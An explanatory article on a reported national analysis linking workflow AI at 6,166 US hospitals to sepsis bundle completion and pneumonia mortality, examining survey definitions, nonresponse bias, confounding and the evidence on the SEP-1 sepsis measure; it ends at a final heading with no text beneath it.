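# Workflow AI and patient outcomes in 6,166 US hospitals

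## What did the analysis of 6,166 hospitals report?

Workflow AI helps run hospital operations, for example by automating routine tasks or scheduling staff. In a national analysis reported in September 2026, researchers looked for links between the technology at 6,166 US hospitals and the care their patients received. Hospitals with certain workflow AI capabilities more often completed the treatment bundle for sepsis, a set of early steps that a federal quality measure requires. They also had lower 30-day pneumonia mortality, the risk-adjusted share of pneumonia patients who die of any cause within 30 days of admission. The links for robotics were narrower and concerned procedures. Access was uneven, with about 114.6 million people living more than 30 minutes from a hospital that the researchers counted as having AI.

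These findings come from a summary that News-Medical, a health news site, published on 14 September 2026. They don't include the size of each difference, its confidence interval or the number of hospitals it is based on. The paper's authors, journal, funding, competing interests, data sources, survey years and full list of AI capabilities are unconfirmed.

The most important omission is the size of the differences, which are described only as "higher" or "lower". In a sample of thousands of hospitals, a gap in bundle completion of either two or ten percentage points can be statistically significant, but for a hospital deciding whether to buy software, two points would be modest and ten would be remarkable. A confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) would show how widely the plausible sizes vary.

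### Sepsis, pneumonia and the federal scores

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs until they begin to fail. At least 1.7 million US adults develop it each year and about 350,000 (about one in five) die, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures cited by UC San Diego Health (2026). CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*, a report on a 2025 survey of hospitals, gives the same proportion for adults and one in ten for children, but it counts patients who go to hospice along with those who die. The 350,000 probably includes hospice patients too. Pew Charitable Trusts' *medical innovations* reports that sepsis contributes to one in three hospital deaths.

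Sepsis needs to be treated quickly, and the federal government checks whether hospitals do this. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans, collects quality data from hospitals and publishes scores that patients can compare. Its sepsis measure, SEP-1, requires staff to give antibiotics, take blood cultures and measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Some patients also need a rapid infusion of fluid, then drugs to raise their blood pressure if the fluid has not done so, then a second check of their fluid levels. Bundle completion is the share of eligible patients who received every step that applied to them.

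Hospitals have a financial reason to care about this number. CMS announced in 2023 that it would start paying hospitals for good SEP-1 results instead of for reporting them, according to *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The article also covers research that casts doubt on whether completing the bundle lowers deaths.

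Pneumonia is an infection that inflames the air sacs of the lungs. CMS publishes a death rate for pneumonia, adjusted for how old and how ill a hospital's patients were on arrival. One headline finding is about this death rate, and the other is about bundle completion, which measures what staff did for sepsis patients. The headline findings do not show that fewer people died of sepsis, although a reader could easily conclude this from hearing that AI "goes with better sepsis care and fewer deaths."

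Workflow AI could plausibly affect either score. Software that schedules nurses could assign more of them to a busy ward. Software that handles paperwork could free time for patients or help a hospital find where its care falls short. Researchers at UC San Diego Health have used small language models to extract information quickly from medical charts, and they report that automating such tasks can lower administrative costs. These examples don't show which tools the hospitals in the September analysis were running, or whether those tools were used in the care of sepsis or pneumonia patients.

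### What the number 6,166 may represent

The 6,166 hospitals appear to be nearly every hospital in the country. *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains* (Liu, 2026) covered almost the same number, 6,173, using two linked 2024 surveys by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the industry's main trade body. The September analysis may well draw on the same family of surveys.

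If it does, probably far fewer than 6,166 hospitals reported anything about AI. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* started with 4,305 general acute care hospitals in the AHA's 2024 Annual Survey, which it describes as the first edition to ask about clinical and operational AI. Only 2,290 of these (53%) gave a substantive answer to at least one AI question. An earlier preprint, *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals*, covered 3,092 hospitals. It linked 2023 AHA data to CMS quality scores, much as the September analysis appears to do.

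Missing scores reduce the sample further. Psychiatric hospitals have no pneumonia death rate, and CMS does not publish rates for hospitals with very few cases. The sepsis and pneumonia findings are therefore probably based on different sets of hospitals, each smaller than 6,166, and the precision of each finding depends on its own set. Researchers can keep the total high by counting hospitals that skipped the AI questions as hospitals without AI, but this risks misclassifying some of them.

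To calculate how many people live more than 30 minutes from an AI-enabled hospital, researchers need locations and a rule for deciding which hospitals have AI. They do not need quality scores, so this calculation could include many more hospitals than the outcome comparisons.

### A dissertation on similar questions

*The great equalizer?* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in business administration at Drexel University, covered much of the same material as the September analysis six months earlier. Johnson combined the AHA's 2024 Annual Survey with County Health Rankings, a public collection of health data, for all 3,143 US counties. Like the September analysis, the dissertation examined AI alongside robotics and measured access with a 30-minute threshold.

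No evidence so far connects the September paper to the dissertation, despite their overlap. Johnson studied counties, and his main outcome was premature death among all residents. His abstract mentions neither sepsis nor pneumonia. The access figures also differ. Johnson found that about 71% of Americans live within 30 minutes of an AI-enabled hospital, which leaves 29%, or about 99 million people in a population of about 340 million, outside that range. The September figure of 114.6 million would be 34% of the population, a difference too large to be explained by rounding. If the two works share an origin, something changed between them, perhaps the list of hospitals or the rule for counting one as AI-enabled.

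Johnson's results are still useful as related evidence. He estimated 933 fewer years of potential life lost per 100,000 people where hospitals used AI to automate routine tasks, and 470 fewer where they used robotics. This County Health Rankings measure of premature death gives more weight to deaths at younger ages. The estimate for automating routine tasks was larger but less certain. After a correction for the number of tests he ran, its q-value was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the q-value for robotics was 0.024.

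### Association and effect

Johnson presents these two numbers as causal estimates. He used one statistical model to predict which counties have the technology and another to predict premature death. The estimates are sound if at least one of the models is right and the data include every important difference between counties with the technology and those without it.

The September analysis is also observational: hospitals chose for their own reasons whether to use a tool, so the design alone cannot establish cause. An association means that hospitals with a tool have better scores than hospitals without it. The tool's effect is the difference between a hospital's score with the tool and the score the same hospital would have had without it. Nobody can observe both scores. Researchers can get around this in an experiment by assigning the tool at random, so that the groups are alike in other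 respects on average.

A hypothetical example shows how differences in staffing alone can produce a large gap between hospitals with and without workflow AI. Suppose 100 well-staffed hospitals complete the bundle for 70% of their sepsis patients, and 100 short-staffed hospitals complete it for 50%. Suppose also that 80 of the well-staffed hospitals and 20 of the short-staffed ones have workflow AI, and that the software has no effect on sepsis care. The hospitals with AI will then average 66% and those without it 54%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap disappears when researchers compare hospitals with similar staffing, but they can only do this if they have staffing data.

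Hospitals differ in how they staff and support their sepsis programs. In the CDC survey, which 5,430 hospitals completed, 93% had a standard process to screen patients for sepsis, but only 36% had a coordinator to run their sepsis program day to day, and 32% gave the program ongoing support from people with formal training in data analytics, information technology and quality improvement. A hospital with such people on staff would plausibly be quicker to install AI and better at completing the bundle, whether or not the AI helped.

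*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals, describes an observational study that followed 70 CMS quality indicators from 2022 to 2025. Hospitals that used AI showed favorable trends for pneumonia mortality, in line with the September analysis, but an unfavorable trend for sepsis treatment compliance, the opposite of what the September researchers reported. According to the review, these associations do not establish how AI affected the scores.

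The two studies may disagree because they define AI differently. Hospitals that use any sort of AI are a much broader category than hospitals with a particular workflow tool, and the periods and samples may differ as well. Chance could also explain the disagreement, since testing 70 indicators at the usual 5% threshold should produce three or four significant results even if AI affects none of them. The September researchers found links for certain workflow capabilities, which suggests that they tested others and found less. The strength of the sepsis and pneumonia evidence depends partly on how many combinations of capability and outcome they tested, and on whether they corrected for that number as Johnson did.

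## How was a hospital counted as having workflow AI?

The September analysis compares hospitals that have workflow AI with hospitals that do not, so its results depend on how the researchers sorted hospitals into these two groups. Neither the survey they used nor the answers that made a hospital "AI-enabled" have been confirmed. The most likely source is the AHA's Annual Survey. In other studies of AHA data from 2024, the share of US hospitals with AI ranges from 7% to 71%, depending on what counts as AI and how researchers treat hospitals that left the questions blank.

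### The likely survey

The number of hospitals points to the AHA. The September total is close to Liu's, and also to the 6,175 hospitals that received the AHA's technology questionnaire in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Totals this high must include psychiatric, rehabilitation and other specialized hospitals, because the country has only 4,376 general acute care hospitals outside the federal government, by the count in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. (Liu describes all 6,173 as acute care hospitals, which is hard to reconcile with that count.)

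The AHA asks about AI in two questionnaires. The Annual Survey covers the hospital as a whole. The IT Supplement covers information technology, and the AHA asks each chief executive to pass it to whoever knows most about the subject. Researchers have used the Supplement's AI questions to study tools inside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. The September analysis used the Annual Survey, which was a better fit for its topics, robotics and the running of the hospital. Johnson's dissertation studied similar topics and also used the Annual Survey.

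It is harder to tell which edition of the survey the September analysis used. The questions on clinical and operational AI were new in 2024, but the AHA had asked about AI before. Baten's *How Are US Hospitals Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* used 2022 data on five uses: predicting patient demand, optimizing workflow, automating routine tasks, scheduling staff and predicting staffing needs. All five are workflow AI. Since Johnson had 2024 data on automating routine tasks, the AHA probably kept these older questions when it added the new ones. The September analysis could have used the older questions, the new ones or both.

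### From answers to "AI-enabled"

*Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* groups the uses covered by the 2024 questions into clinical and operational. The clinical uses are diagnostics, predictive analytics, decision support, surgery, patient communication, population health management and emergency resource allocation. The operational uses are billing and payment (revenue cycle management), supply chains, workforce management, patient flow, demand forecasting and operational efficiency. Workflow AI corresponds most closely to the operational group.

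Under this division, software that warns staff of possible sepsis is a clinical tool, so a hospital could use it and still count as having no workflow AI. Another hospital could qualify through billing software alone, which is unlikely to get antibiotics to patients sooner. A link with sepsis bundle completion would be more plausible for staffing or patient flow software than for billing software, but combining all the operational uses into one score would hide the difference.

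Hospitals report their stage of adoption for each use of AI. The answers include exploring, pilot or testing, expanding, full integration and "don't know." The scale appears to have five stages, the lowest being no use. Researchers then need a rule for converting these stages into a yes or a no.

The private-equity study counts a hospital as an adopter only if it has fully integrated AI in at least one use. A hospital that is halfway through installing a scheduling tool on all its wards counts as a non-adopter, as does one that has never considered such a tool. The study treats "don't know" as a missing answer. After adjusting for size, location, teaching status and other characteristics, it estimates that 33% of hospitals owned by private equity firms had adopted AI, compared with 9% of other for-profit hospitals and 32% of not-for-profit hospitals, a group that includes government hospitals.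 For operational uses alone, the estimates were 4%, 4% and 7% respectively, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The researchers also compared only the fully integrated hospitals with those at the lowest stage, leaving out the hospitals in between. Private-equity hospitals were still ahead of other for-profit hospitals, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. A rule that moves a few hundred hospitals from one group to another can change whether a result is significant, and the same could be true of the September findings.

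Liu used a much looser rule. He added up each hospital's answers about eight clinical and six operational uses of AI, giving separate scores of up to 40 and 30, which works out to a maximum of five points per use. Any hospital with a score above zero counted as an active adopter, even if it hadn't fully integrated AI for any use. Liu then split the adopters at the median into a low and a high tier.

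Some of Liu's adopters may even have had no AI. If the lowest answer on the five-stage scale earned one point, a hospital with no AI in any of the eight clinical uses would have scored 8, which is the lower quartile of the low clinical tier. The same hospitals' operational scores have a lower quartile of 6, the score a hospital would have received if it had no AI in any of the six operational uses. This may be a coincidence, and Liu may have recoded the lowest answer as zero before adding up the scores. If he did not, many of the hospitals in his low tier were counted as adopters just for answering the survey.

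### What a "yes" leaves out

Even full integration doesn't show how good a tool is, how staff use it or what it does for patients, as the private-equity researchers acknowledge. Two hospitals that report AI in workforce management could be using different products, one that predicts next week's staffing needs and another that only fills gaps in the roster.

A yes also applies to the whole hospital, although the software may run in only part of it. If a tool raises bundle completion by five percentage points on the wards that use it, and those wards treat a fifth of the hospital's sepsis patients, the hospital's overall score rises by one point. A study that compares whole hospitals could therefore miss the tool's benefit. It could also credit the tool with improvements on wards that never used it.

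The survey data also don't show when a hospital started using AI. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) instructs hospitals to answer as of the day they complete the form, so a hospital that started using its software a week earlier gives the same answer as one that has used it for three years. If the quality scores come from an earlier period, some of the patients they cover were treated before the hospital had the tool. Repeated surveys should help, since the American Hospital Association (2026) lists AI adoption among the topics its IT Survey covers every year. Researchers will be able to see roughly when a hospital's answer changed and compare its scores before and after.

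Hospitals may also overlook AI that they already have, because vendors increasingly build it into other products and the person filling in the survey may not think of a feature in the health record system as an AI tool. According to the private-equity study, its measure does not capture these built-in tools. Some of the hospitals counted as having no AI in comparisons based on such surveys are therefore probably using it.

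*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) used customer records from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, so its data did not depend on what an administrator knew or remembered. Ambient AI listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. Nearly two-thirds of the hospitals that use Epic had adopted it. However, the researchers counted a hospital as an adopter if its health system had adopted the tool, so some of these hospitals may have had few or no doctors using it.

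### How the definition changes the national rate

The highest national rate for 2024 is 71%, from the IT Supplement's questions on predictive AI. Predictive AI estimates what is likely to happen to a patient, such as a return to the hospital after discharge. Healthcare Dive reported that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records that year, up from 66% in 2023. This broad figure includes hospitals that use a single risk score.

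Generative AI, which produces text such as a draft reply to a patient's message, was much less common than predictive AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that 31.5% of hospitals in the same survey had it in their health records. That figure is based on 2,174 hospitals that answered the AI questions, weighted to represent all 4,376 non-federal general acute care hospitals. By the 2025 IT Supplement, generative AI had become more common than predictive AI, as the title of *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* indicates. Because adoption changed so quickly, a hospital's answer from 2024 is a poor guide to what it was running in 2025.

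The Annual Survey gives lower rates under the full-integration rule. Of the 2,290 general acute care hospitals that answered at least one AI question in 2024, 749 (33%) had fully integrated AI for at least one use. For operational uses, the closest match to workflow AI, the share was 13%. Baten's figure for 2022 was 18.7%, or 1,107 hospitals with at least one of the five workflow uses. The two figures come from different questions, counting rules and sets of hospitals, so they are not evidence that workflow AI declined from 2022 to 2024.

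| What counts as having AI | Data | Hospitals in the denominator | Share with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI in the health record | 2024 IT Supplement | Non-federal acute care hospitals | 71% | Healthcare Dive |
| Ambient AI, adopted by the hospital's health system | Epic customer records | Hospitals that use Epic | Nearly two-thirds | *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* |
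| Any clinical AI score above zero | 2024 AHA surveys | 6,173 hospitals, including those that left the questions blank | 44% | Liu |
| Full integration in any clinical or operational use | 2024 Annual Survey | 2,290 general acute care hospitals that answered | 33% | *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* |
| Generative AI in the health record | 2024 IT Supplement | 4,376 non-federal general acute care hospitals, estimated from 2,174 | 31.5% | *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* |
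| Any of five workflow uses | 2022 AHA data | About 5,920 hospitals | 18.7% | Baten |
| Full integration in any operational use | 2024 Annual Survey | 2,205 general acute care hospitals that answered | 13% | *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* |

Baten's 1,107 hospitals are 18.7% of his total, so the total is about 5,920. That is close to every hospital in the country, and so many probably did not answer questions about AI. Baten probably counted hospitals that left the questions blank as hospitals without AI.

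### Hospitals that did not answer

Missing responses are common enough to change the results. In the private-equity study, the response rate was 58% for not-for-profit hospitals, 31% for hospitals owned by private equity firms and 25% for other for-profit hospitals.

Among the hospitals that answered, private-equity and not-for-profit hospitals had adopted AI at similar rates, 31% and 34% before adjustment. If every blank counts as a no, the rates fall to 10% and 20%, and not-for-profit hospitals appear twice as likely to have AI. This gap arises almost entirely because private-equity hospitals answered the survey less often. The researchers ran a similar check and also found lower adoption at private-equity hospitals when they counted blanks as non-adoption. Counted this way, the national rate is 17% for any AI and 7% for operational AI, about half the rates among hospitals that answered.

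Researchers who use the IT Supplement usually weight the responses to account for hospitals that didn't respond. For the 2025 edition, 2,351 non-federal acute care hospitals responded, or 55%. The researchers estimated each hospital's chance of responding from its size, ownership, region and similar characteristics, then gave more weight to respondents with a lower chance. For example, a respondent with a 25% chance counts as four hospitals. This works well if hospitals that respond are like those with the same characteristics that don't. But if hospitals with ambitious AI programs are more willing to fill in a survey about AI than otherwise similar hospitals, the weighted rate of AI use will still be too high.

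Liu's lowest clinical tier combines hospitals that reported no AI with hospitals that skipped every clinical AI question. It holds 3,441 of the 6,173 hospitals (56%). Liu explains that the data do not allow him to separate the two groups reliably, so he labels the tier "no reported AI adoption". The label is fair, but a reader could easily take it to mean that more than half of US hospitals have no clinical AI.

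Most of these 3,441 hospitals probably skipped the questions. Ninety-one percent of them also did not report how many video visits they provided, which suggests they left large parts of the survey blank. Among the 2,652 hospitals that did report video visits, 89% had a clinical AI score above zero, compared with 44% of the whole sample.

This affects Liu's main finding, that the volume of video visits was the strongest predictor of AI adoption. Hospitals that skip one part of a survey tend to skip others, so a model can seem to predict AI adoption when it is partly predicting who answered. Liu checked this by repeating the analysis on only the hospitals that had reported their video visits. Volume was still the strongest predictor, but the clinical model's accuracy fell from 78% to 65%. Its agreement with the true tiers beyond chance fell from 0.62 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. A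 good deal of the model's original performance therefore came from missing answers.

### What happens to a comparison of outcomes

Misclassifying hospitals can distort a comparison of outcomes as well as an adoption rate. In an invented group of 1,000 hospitals, 350 have AI. The hospitals with AI complete the sepsis bundle for 65% of their patients and the others for 60%, a true difference of five percentage points. Only 500 hospitals answer the survey, including 175 of those with AI. The other 175 hospitals with AI do not answer.

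A researcher who codes every blank as a no will count 175 hospitals as users and 825 as non-users, though 175 of the 825 (21%) do have AI. These misclassified hospitals raise the non-user average from 60% to about 61.1%, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups from 5 points to 3.9. Mixing users into the comparison group makes the link look weaker than it is, so researchers sometimes argue that their estimate is conservative.

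That argument assumes that hospitals that answer the survey are otherwise like those that do not. It fails if the hospitals that answer are better run, which seems plausible, since a hospital with enough administrative staff to complete a long survey may also have enough to track its sepsis care. Suppose that in the same 1,000 hospitals, those that answer complete the bundle four points more often than those that do not, whether or not they have AI. The 175 recognized users now average 69%, and the 825 supposed non-users average about 62.6%, because most of them did not answer. The researcher would find a difference of 6.4 points instead of the true 5. If AI had no effect, the researcher would still find a difference of 2.4 points.

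With these numbers, the two errors cancel when hospitals that answer are 1.75 points better than those that don't. The researcher understates the true difference if the advantage is smaller than that and overstates it if the advantage is larger, so even a modest advantage can make the supposedly conservative estimate too high.

Leaving out hospitals with blank answers would give the correct five points in both versions of the example. But it would remove half the sample, and the result would apply only to the kinds of hospital that answer surveys. Confounding among those hospitals would also remain.

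The September researchers may have coded blank answers as no, but this is unconfirmed. They may instead have estimated the missing answers from those of similar hospitals, or left hospitals that didn't answer out of the outcome comparisons while still counting them in the total. Coding blanks as no would also inflate the number of people who seem to live far from an AI-enabled hospital.

The researchers could check the direction of the bias by comparing the sepsis and pneumonia scores of hospitals that answered the AHA's questions with those of hospitals that did not, since CMS publishes scores for both groups. If the hospitals that answered do clearly better, and the researchers coded blanks as no, part of the reported advantage of workflow AI comes from differences between hospitals that answer surveys and hospitals that don't.

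## What does higher sepsis bundle completion mean for patients?

Higher bundle completion is weak evidence that more sepsis patients survived. Three studies of SEP-1, covering about 178,000 hospital stays in total, found no clear fall in deaths, either after the policy began or among patients who received the whole bundle. Some individual steps, especially early antibiotics, were linked to better survival. Even if workflow AI raised the scores in the September analysis, the benefit to patients would depend on which steps improved and whether they got treatment sooner.

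### Who counts, and when the clock starts

SEP-1 applies to hospitalized adults whose diagnosis codes indicate sepsis. It excludes patients who transferred from another acute care hospital, stayed more than 120 days, or had already received intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics for at least 24 hours when their sepsis began. Baghdadi, Brook and colleagues (2020) applied these exclusions at four University of California hospitals in *Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality*. CMS revises the detailed rules periodically, so the rules used for the September scores may differ slightly.

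The deadlines run from "time zero," the first moment when a chart shows suspected infection, signs of inflammation throughout the body and a failing organ, all within six hours (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle*). A heart rate above 90 and a temperature above 100.9°F are together enough to show inflammation. A systolic blood pressure below 90 is one sign of organ failure.

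Reviewers often disagree about time zero. Suppose a doctor notes possible pneumonia at 1 pm in a patient with a fever and a fast pulse, and the patient gets antibiotics at 5 pm. One reviewer finds the first low blood pressure at 3 pm, so the antibiotics came two hours after time zero, within the three-hour limit. Another reviewer notices a low reading at 1:30 pm, which makes the same dose half an hour late.

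### The required steps

| Step | Which patients need it | Deadline after time zero |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate | All | 3 hours |
| Take blood cultures | All | 3 hours |
| Give broad-spectrum antibiotics | All | 3 hours |
| Give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight | Those with low blood pressure or a lactate of 4 mmol/L or more | 3 hours |
| Measure lactate again | Those whose first lactate was above 2 mmol/L | 6 hours |
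| Start vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | Those in septic shock whose pressure stays low | 6 hours |
| Reassess fluid levels and circulation, and record it | Those in septic shock | 6 hours |

The fluid comes to 2.4 liters for a patient who weighs 80 kilograms. A patient with normal blood pressure and normal lactate needs only the first three steps, while a patient in shock may need all seven. Staff therefore have the most chances to miss a step when treating the sickest patients. This affects any comparison of survival, because these patients are also the most likely to die.

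### One late step

SEP-1 is all-or-nothing, so a patient who misses one required step fails the whole measure. Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with pneumonia and reaches time zero at 2 pm. Staff draw blood for lactate and cultures at 2:20 and start antibiotics at 2:45. Her blood pressure is normal, so she doesn't need the fluid. Her lactate is slightly high at 2.6, so she needs a second test by 8 pm, but the evening shift draws it at 8:15. She fails SEP-1, and her hospital gets the same zero for her as for a patient who waited nine hours for antibiotics.

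Many patients miss full credit by one step, as she did. Baghdadi and colleagues checked six of the seven steps, leaving out the reassessment because the health record had no suitable field for it. Of the 4,108 patients whose sepsis began before or in the emergency department, about 40% received full credit. Among those who failed, 65% had five of the six steps. If staff had completed the missing step for each of these patients, completion would have risen from 40% to 79%.

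A small change in care can therefore cause a large change in the score. Suppose a hospital performs each of six steps for 90% of patients, and misses on different steps are unrelated. Then 53% of patients will receive all six. At 95% per step, the figure is 74%. A hospital could gain 20 points through many small improvements, or by fixing a single weak step such as the repeat lactate test. This sensitivity may be another reason the observational study described in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* disagreed with the September analysis about sepsis.

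### Faster treatment or fuller records

Workflow AI could raise the score by getting patients treated sooner. In the example above, one more nurse on the evening shift might have drawn the second lactate on time.

Clinical AI can do this more directly. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a 255-bed community hospital that automatically screened every inpatient for sepsis using six clinical variables. Such a tool isn't workflow AI, but hospitals with scheduling software may well have a sepsis alert too. The alert could then explain a better score that the analysis links to scheduling.

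Software could also raise the SEP-1 score without changing anyone's care, because reviewers determine it from the chart. A full manual review has 63 steps, according to HospiMedica's *AI system enables real time sepsis quality assessment and improves adherence*. At UC San Diego Health, Boussina and colleagues compared a language model with 100 manual reviews by three non-clinician specialists from an outside vendor. Reviewers can credit only the care they find in the chart, so a case fails if a doctor rechecks the circulation of a patient in shock but forgets to write it down. Software that drafts the note could turn this failure into a pass without helping the patient.

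Hospitals have reason to look for such passes now that SEP-1 results affect their Medicare payments (Ford, 2025, *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*). But better documentation isn't necessarily gaming, because a complete chart helps the next doctor and feedback based on charts can change what staff do. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a randomized trial in San Diego that tested the effect of such feedback.

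Fuller records can also change which patients are counted. If software prompts doctors to record sepsis in milder cases, the hospital gains eligible patients who need fewer steps and are less likely to die. Its completion rate could rise and its sepsis death rate could fall even if staff treated every patient as before. Rhee and colleagues raise this problem about earlier studies of sepsis bundles, because hospitals usually start looking harder for sepsis when they introduce a bundle.

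Time stamps in electronic health records would help to separate these explanations, because they show when a nurse gave a drug and when the laboratory received a sample. Researchers could measure the minutes from time zero to the first antibiotic dose at the same hospitals before and after they adopted a tool, and compare the change with the change at hospitals that did not adopt one. They would need to identify sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results, because diagnosis codes shift with documentation habits. If antibiotics arrive sooner, care has changed. If treatment times stay the same and most of the gain comes from the reassessment step, better records are the likelier explanation.

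The September analysis probably could not make this check, because a hospital's overall completion rate contains no treatment times.

### Deaths after SEP-1 began

Rhee and colleagues compared deaths before and after CMS introduced SEP-1 in October 2015, using records of 117,510 adults who arrived at 114 hospitals with suspected sepsis between October 2013 and December 2017. They identified sepsis from the same vital signs and laboratory results throughout, so doctors diagnosing it more often could not distort the trend. They tested whether mortality changed suddenly when the policy began or whether its trend changed afterwards.

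Lactate testing within 24 hours rose from 55% of patients in the first quarter of the study to 77% in the last. Part of that increase was an immediate jump when SEP-1 began, but the jump was statistically significant only in a model that assumed no change in slope. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics also rose, but it was already rising before SEP-1, and the policy did not measurably speed up the increase.

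The combined rate of death in hospital and discharge to hospice did not fall after SEP-1, going from 20.3% to 20.4%. Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, but discharges to hospice rose from 6.3% to 7.2%. Because more patients were dying elsewhere, a researcher who looked only at deaths in hospital could have wrongly credited the policy with an improvement.

The study is good evidence against a dramatic benefit from SEP-1, but it can't exclude a moderate one. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and the existing trend, the odds ratio for death or hospice was 0.94 (confidence interval 0.70 to 1.29), where a value below 1 favors SEP-1. For a group with 20% mortality, this interval corresponds to mortality between about 15% and 24% with SEP-1. The study also tracked lactate testing and antibiotic use within 24 hours, not the three hours SEP-1 requires, and had no reliable data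 on fluids.

*Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes After the Introduction of the Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure* (Barbash, Davis and colleagues, 2021) examined SEP-1 using 54,225 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 at 11 hospitals run by UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh's health system. Two years after SEP-1 began, the share of patients who had a lactate test within three hours was 23.7 percentage points higher than expected, according to Physician's Weekly. Other changes in treatment were smaller, and clinical outcomes did not improve.

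The UPMC study had no control group, so its estimate assumes that earlier trends would have continued without SEP-1, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Sepsis performance measure implementation not associated with clinical outcomes improvement* points out. UPMC was also an unusual place to test the policy because it had worked on sepsis for years. Barbash acknowledges in the McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine's *Federal Policy to Reduce Sepsis Deaths Mostly Ineffective* that UPMC's hospitals may already have made the gains SEP-1 could bring elsewhere. The 114-hospital study partly addresses this concern, since most of its hospitals had fewer than 200 beds and nearly two-thirds were not teaching hospitals.

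In both studies, staff changed care by testing more patients for lactate, but deaths did not clearly fall. Evidence that workflow AI changed care as well as records would therefore not be enough to show that it saved lives.

### Survival among patients who received the whole bundle

A policy can fail because hospitals respond weakly to it, even if the treatment works, so another approach is to compare patients who received the bundle with patients who did not. In the California study, 16.2% of the emergency patients who received the whole bundle died in hospital, compared with 19.7% of those who did not. This difference may not reflect a benefit of the bundle, because the two groups were very different. Septic shock affected 47% of the patients who did not receive the whole bundle and 27% of those who did.

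When Baghdadi and colleagues matched patients on severity, age, other illnesses and hospital, the difference in mortality shrank to 0.07 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 2.9 points higher. For patients whose sepsis began on a ward, the difference was 0.4 points, with a wider interval. Patients who received the full bundle also spent slightly longer on vasopressors, but this may only be because starting vasopressors is one of the bundle's steps.

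Some individual steps were more strongly associated with lower mortality than completion of the whole bundle. Across all 6,404 patients, early broad-spectrum antibiotics were associated with mortality 3.8 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 7.6). Among emergency patients, early lactate testing was associated with mortality 7.6 percentage points lower. The test doesn't treat sepsis, so this result probably reflects doctors who recognized sepsis early and acted on it.

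The scoring explains much of why individual steps help patients but completing the whole bundle does not. Most of the emergency patients whose care was scored as failing had received five of the six steps, so the researchers were largely comparing complete care with nearly complete care. If antibiotics provide most of the benefit and most patients in both groups received them, the two groups should have similar death rates.

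Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* shows how much routine data can miss. For the study, researchers read the full charts of 590 patients treated at four academic hospitals between 2019 and 2022, 57% of whom received compliant care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle*. Patients whose care was not compliant were more often confused, had no fever, or had another illness at the same time. Many needed a breathing tube or a central line, which takes up staff time. Compliance appeared to protect patients before the researchers adjusted for such features, but the association disappeared after adjustment.

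The same problem could affect a comparison of hospitals. A hospital that treats more patients with confusing symptoms will tend to have lower bundle completion and more deaths, even if its staff are as good as those at other hospitals. Adjusting for bed count and teaching status would correct for only part of this.

### The case for the bundle

None of these studies is a randomized trial of SEP-1 or suggests that doctors should stop giving early antibiotics. The bundle's defenders can point to several observational studies in which sepsis deaths fell after hospitals adopted a bundle. Rhee and colleagues, who are skeptical of SEP-1, cite these studies and credit the measure with prompting hospitals nationwide to work on sepsis. A national measure also makes it harder for a hospital to ignore slow treatment.

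HMS (2026), a quality consortium of Michigan hospitals, provides more recent evidence in favor. It scored hospitals from 0 to 28 on the strength of their sepsis programs, using the Core Elements, CDC's guide to running such a program. Hospitals with stronger programs had lower risk-adjusted sepsis mortality, even after adjustment for hospital size, teaching status, ownership and other characteristics. They also had higher SEP-1 scores.

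These links are modest. The correlation between program strength and SEP-1 was 0.30, so program strength accounts for about 9% of the variation in SEP-1 scores. The equivalent for mortality is about 7%. Strong programs may save lives by completing the bundle, or they may save lives in other ways, such as spotting sepsis earlier, and also complete more bundles. HMS's results fit both explanations. If the second is right, a high SEP-1 score would still be a useful sign of a good hospital, but software that raised only the score would not help patients.

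Critics of the measure worry that it could harm patients. Staff working against a deadline may give powerful antibiotics to patients who turn out not to have an infection, or give too much fluid. They may also focus on sepsis and miss another serious illness. Several healthcare associations have objected that SEP-1 promotes outdated practice, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

In 2026 the Infectious Diseases Society of America announced recommendations from several medical societies under the title *New multisociety recommendations outline hospital strategies to improve sepsis outcomes*. The recommendations cover what a hospital can do as an organization, which HMS also measured. One can support hospital sepsis programs and still doubt SEP-1, because a hospital can build a strong program without making an all-or-nothing score its goal.

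### How many lives a higher score could represent

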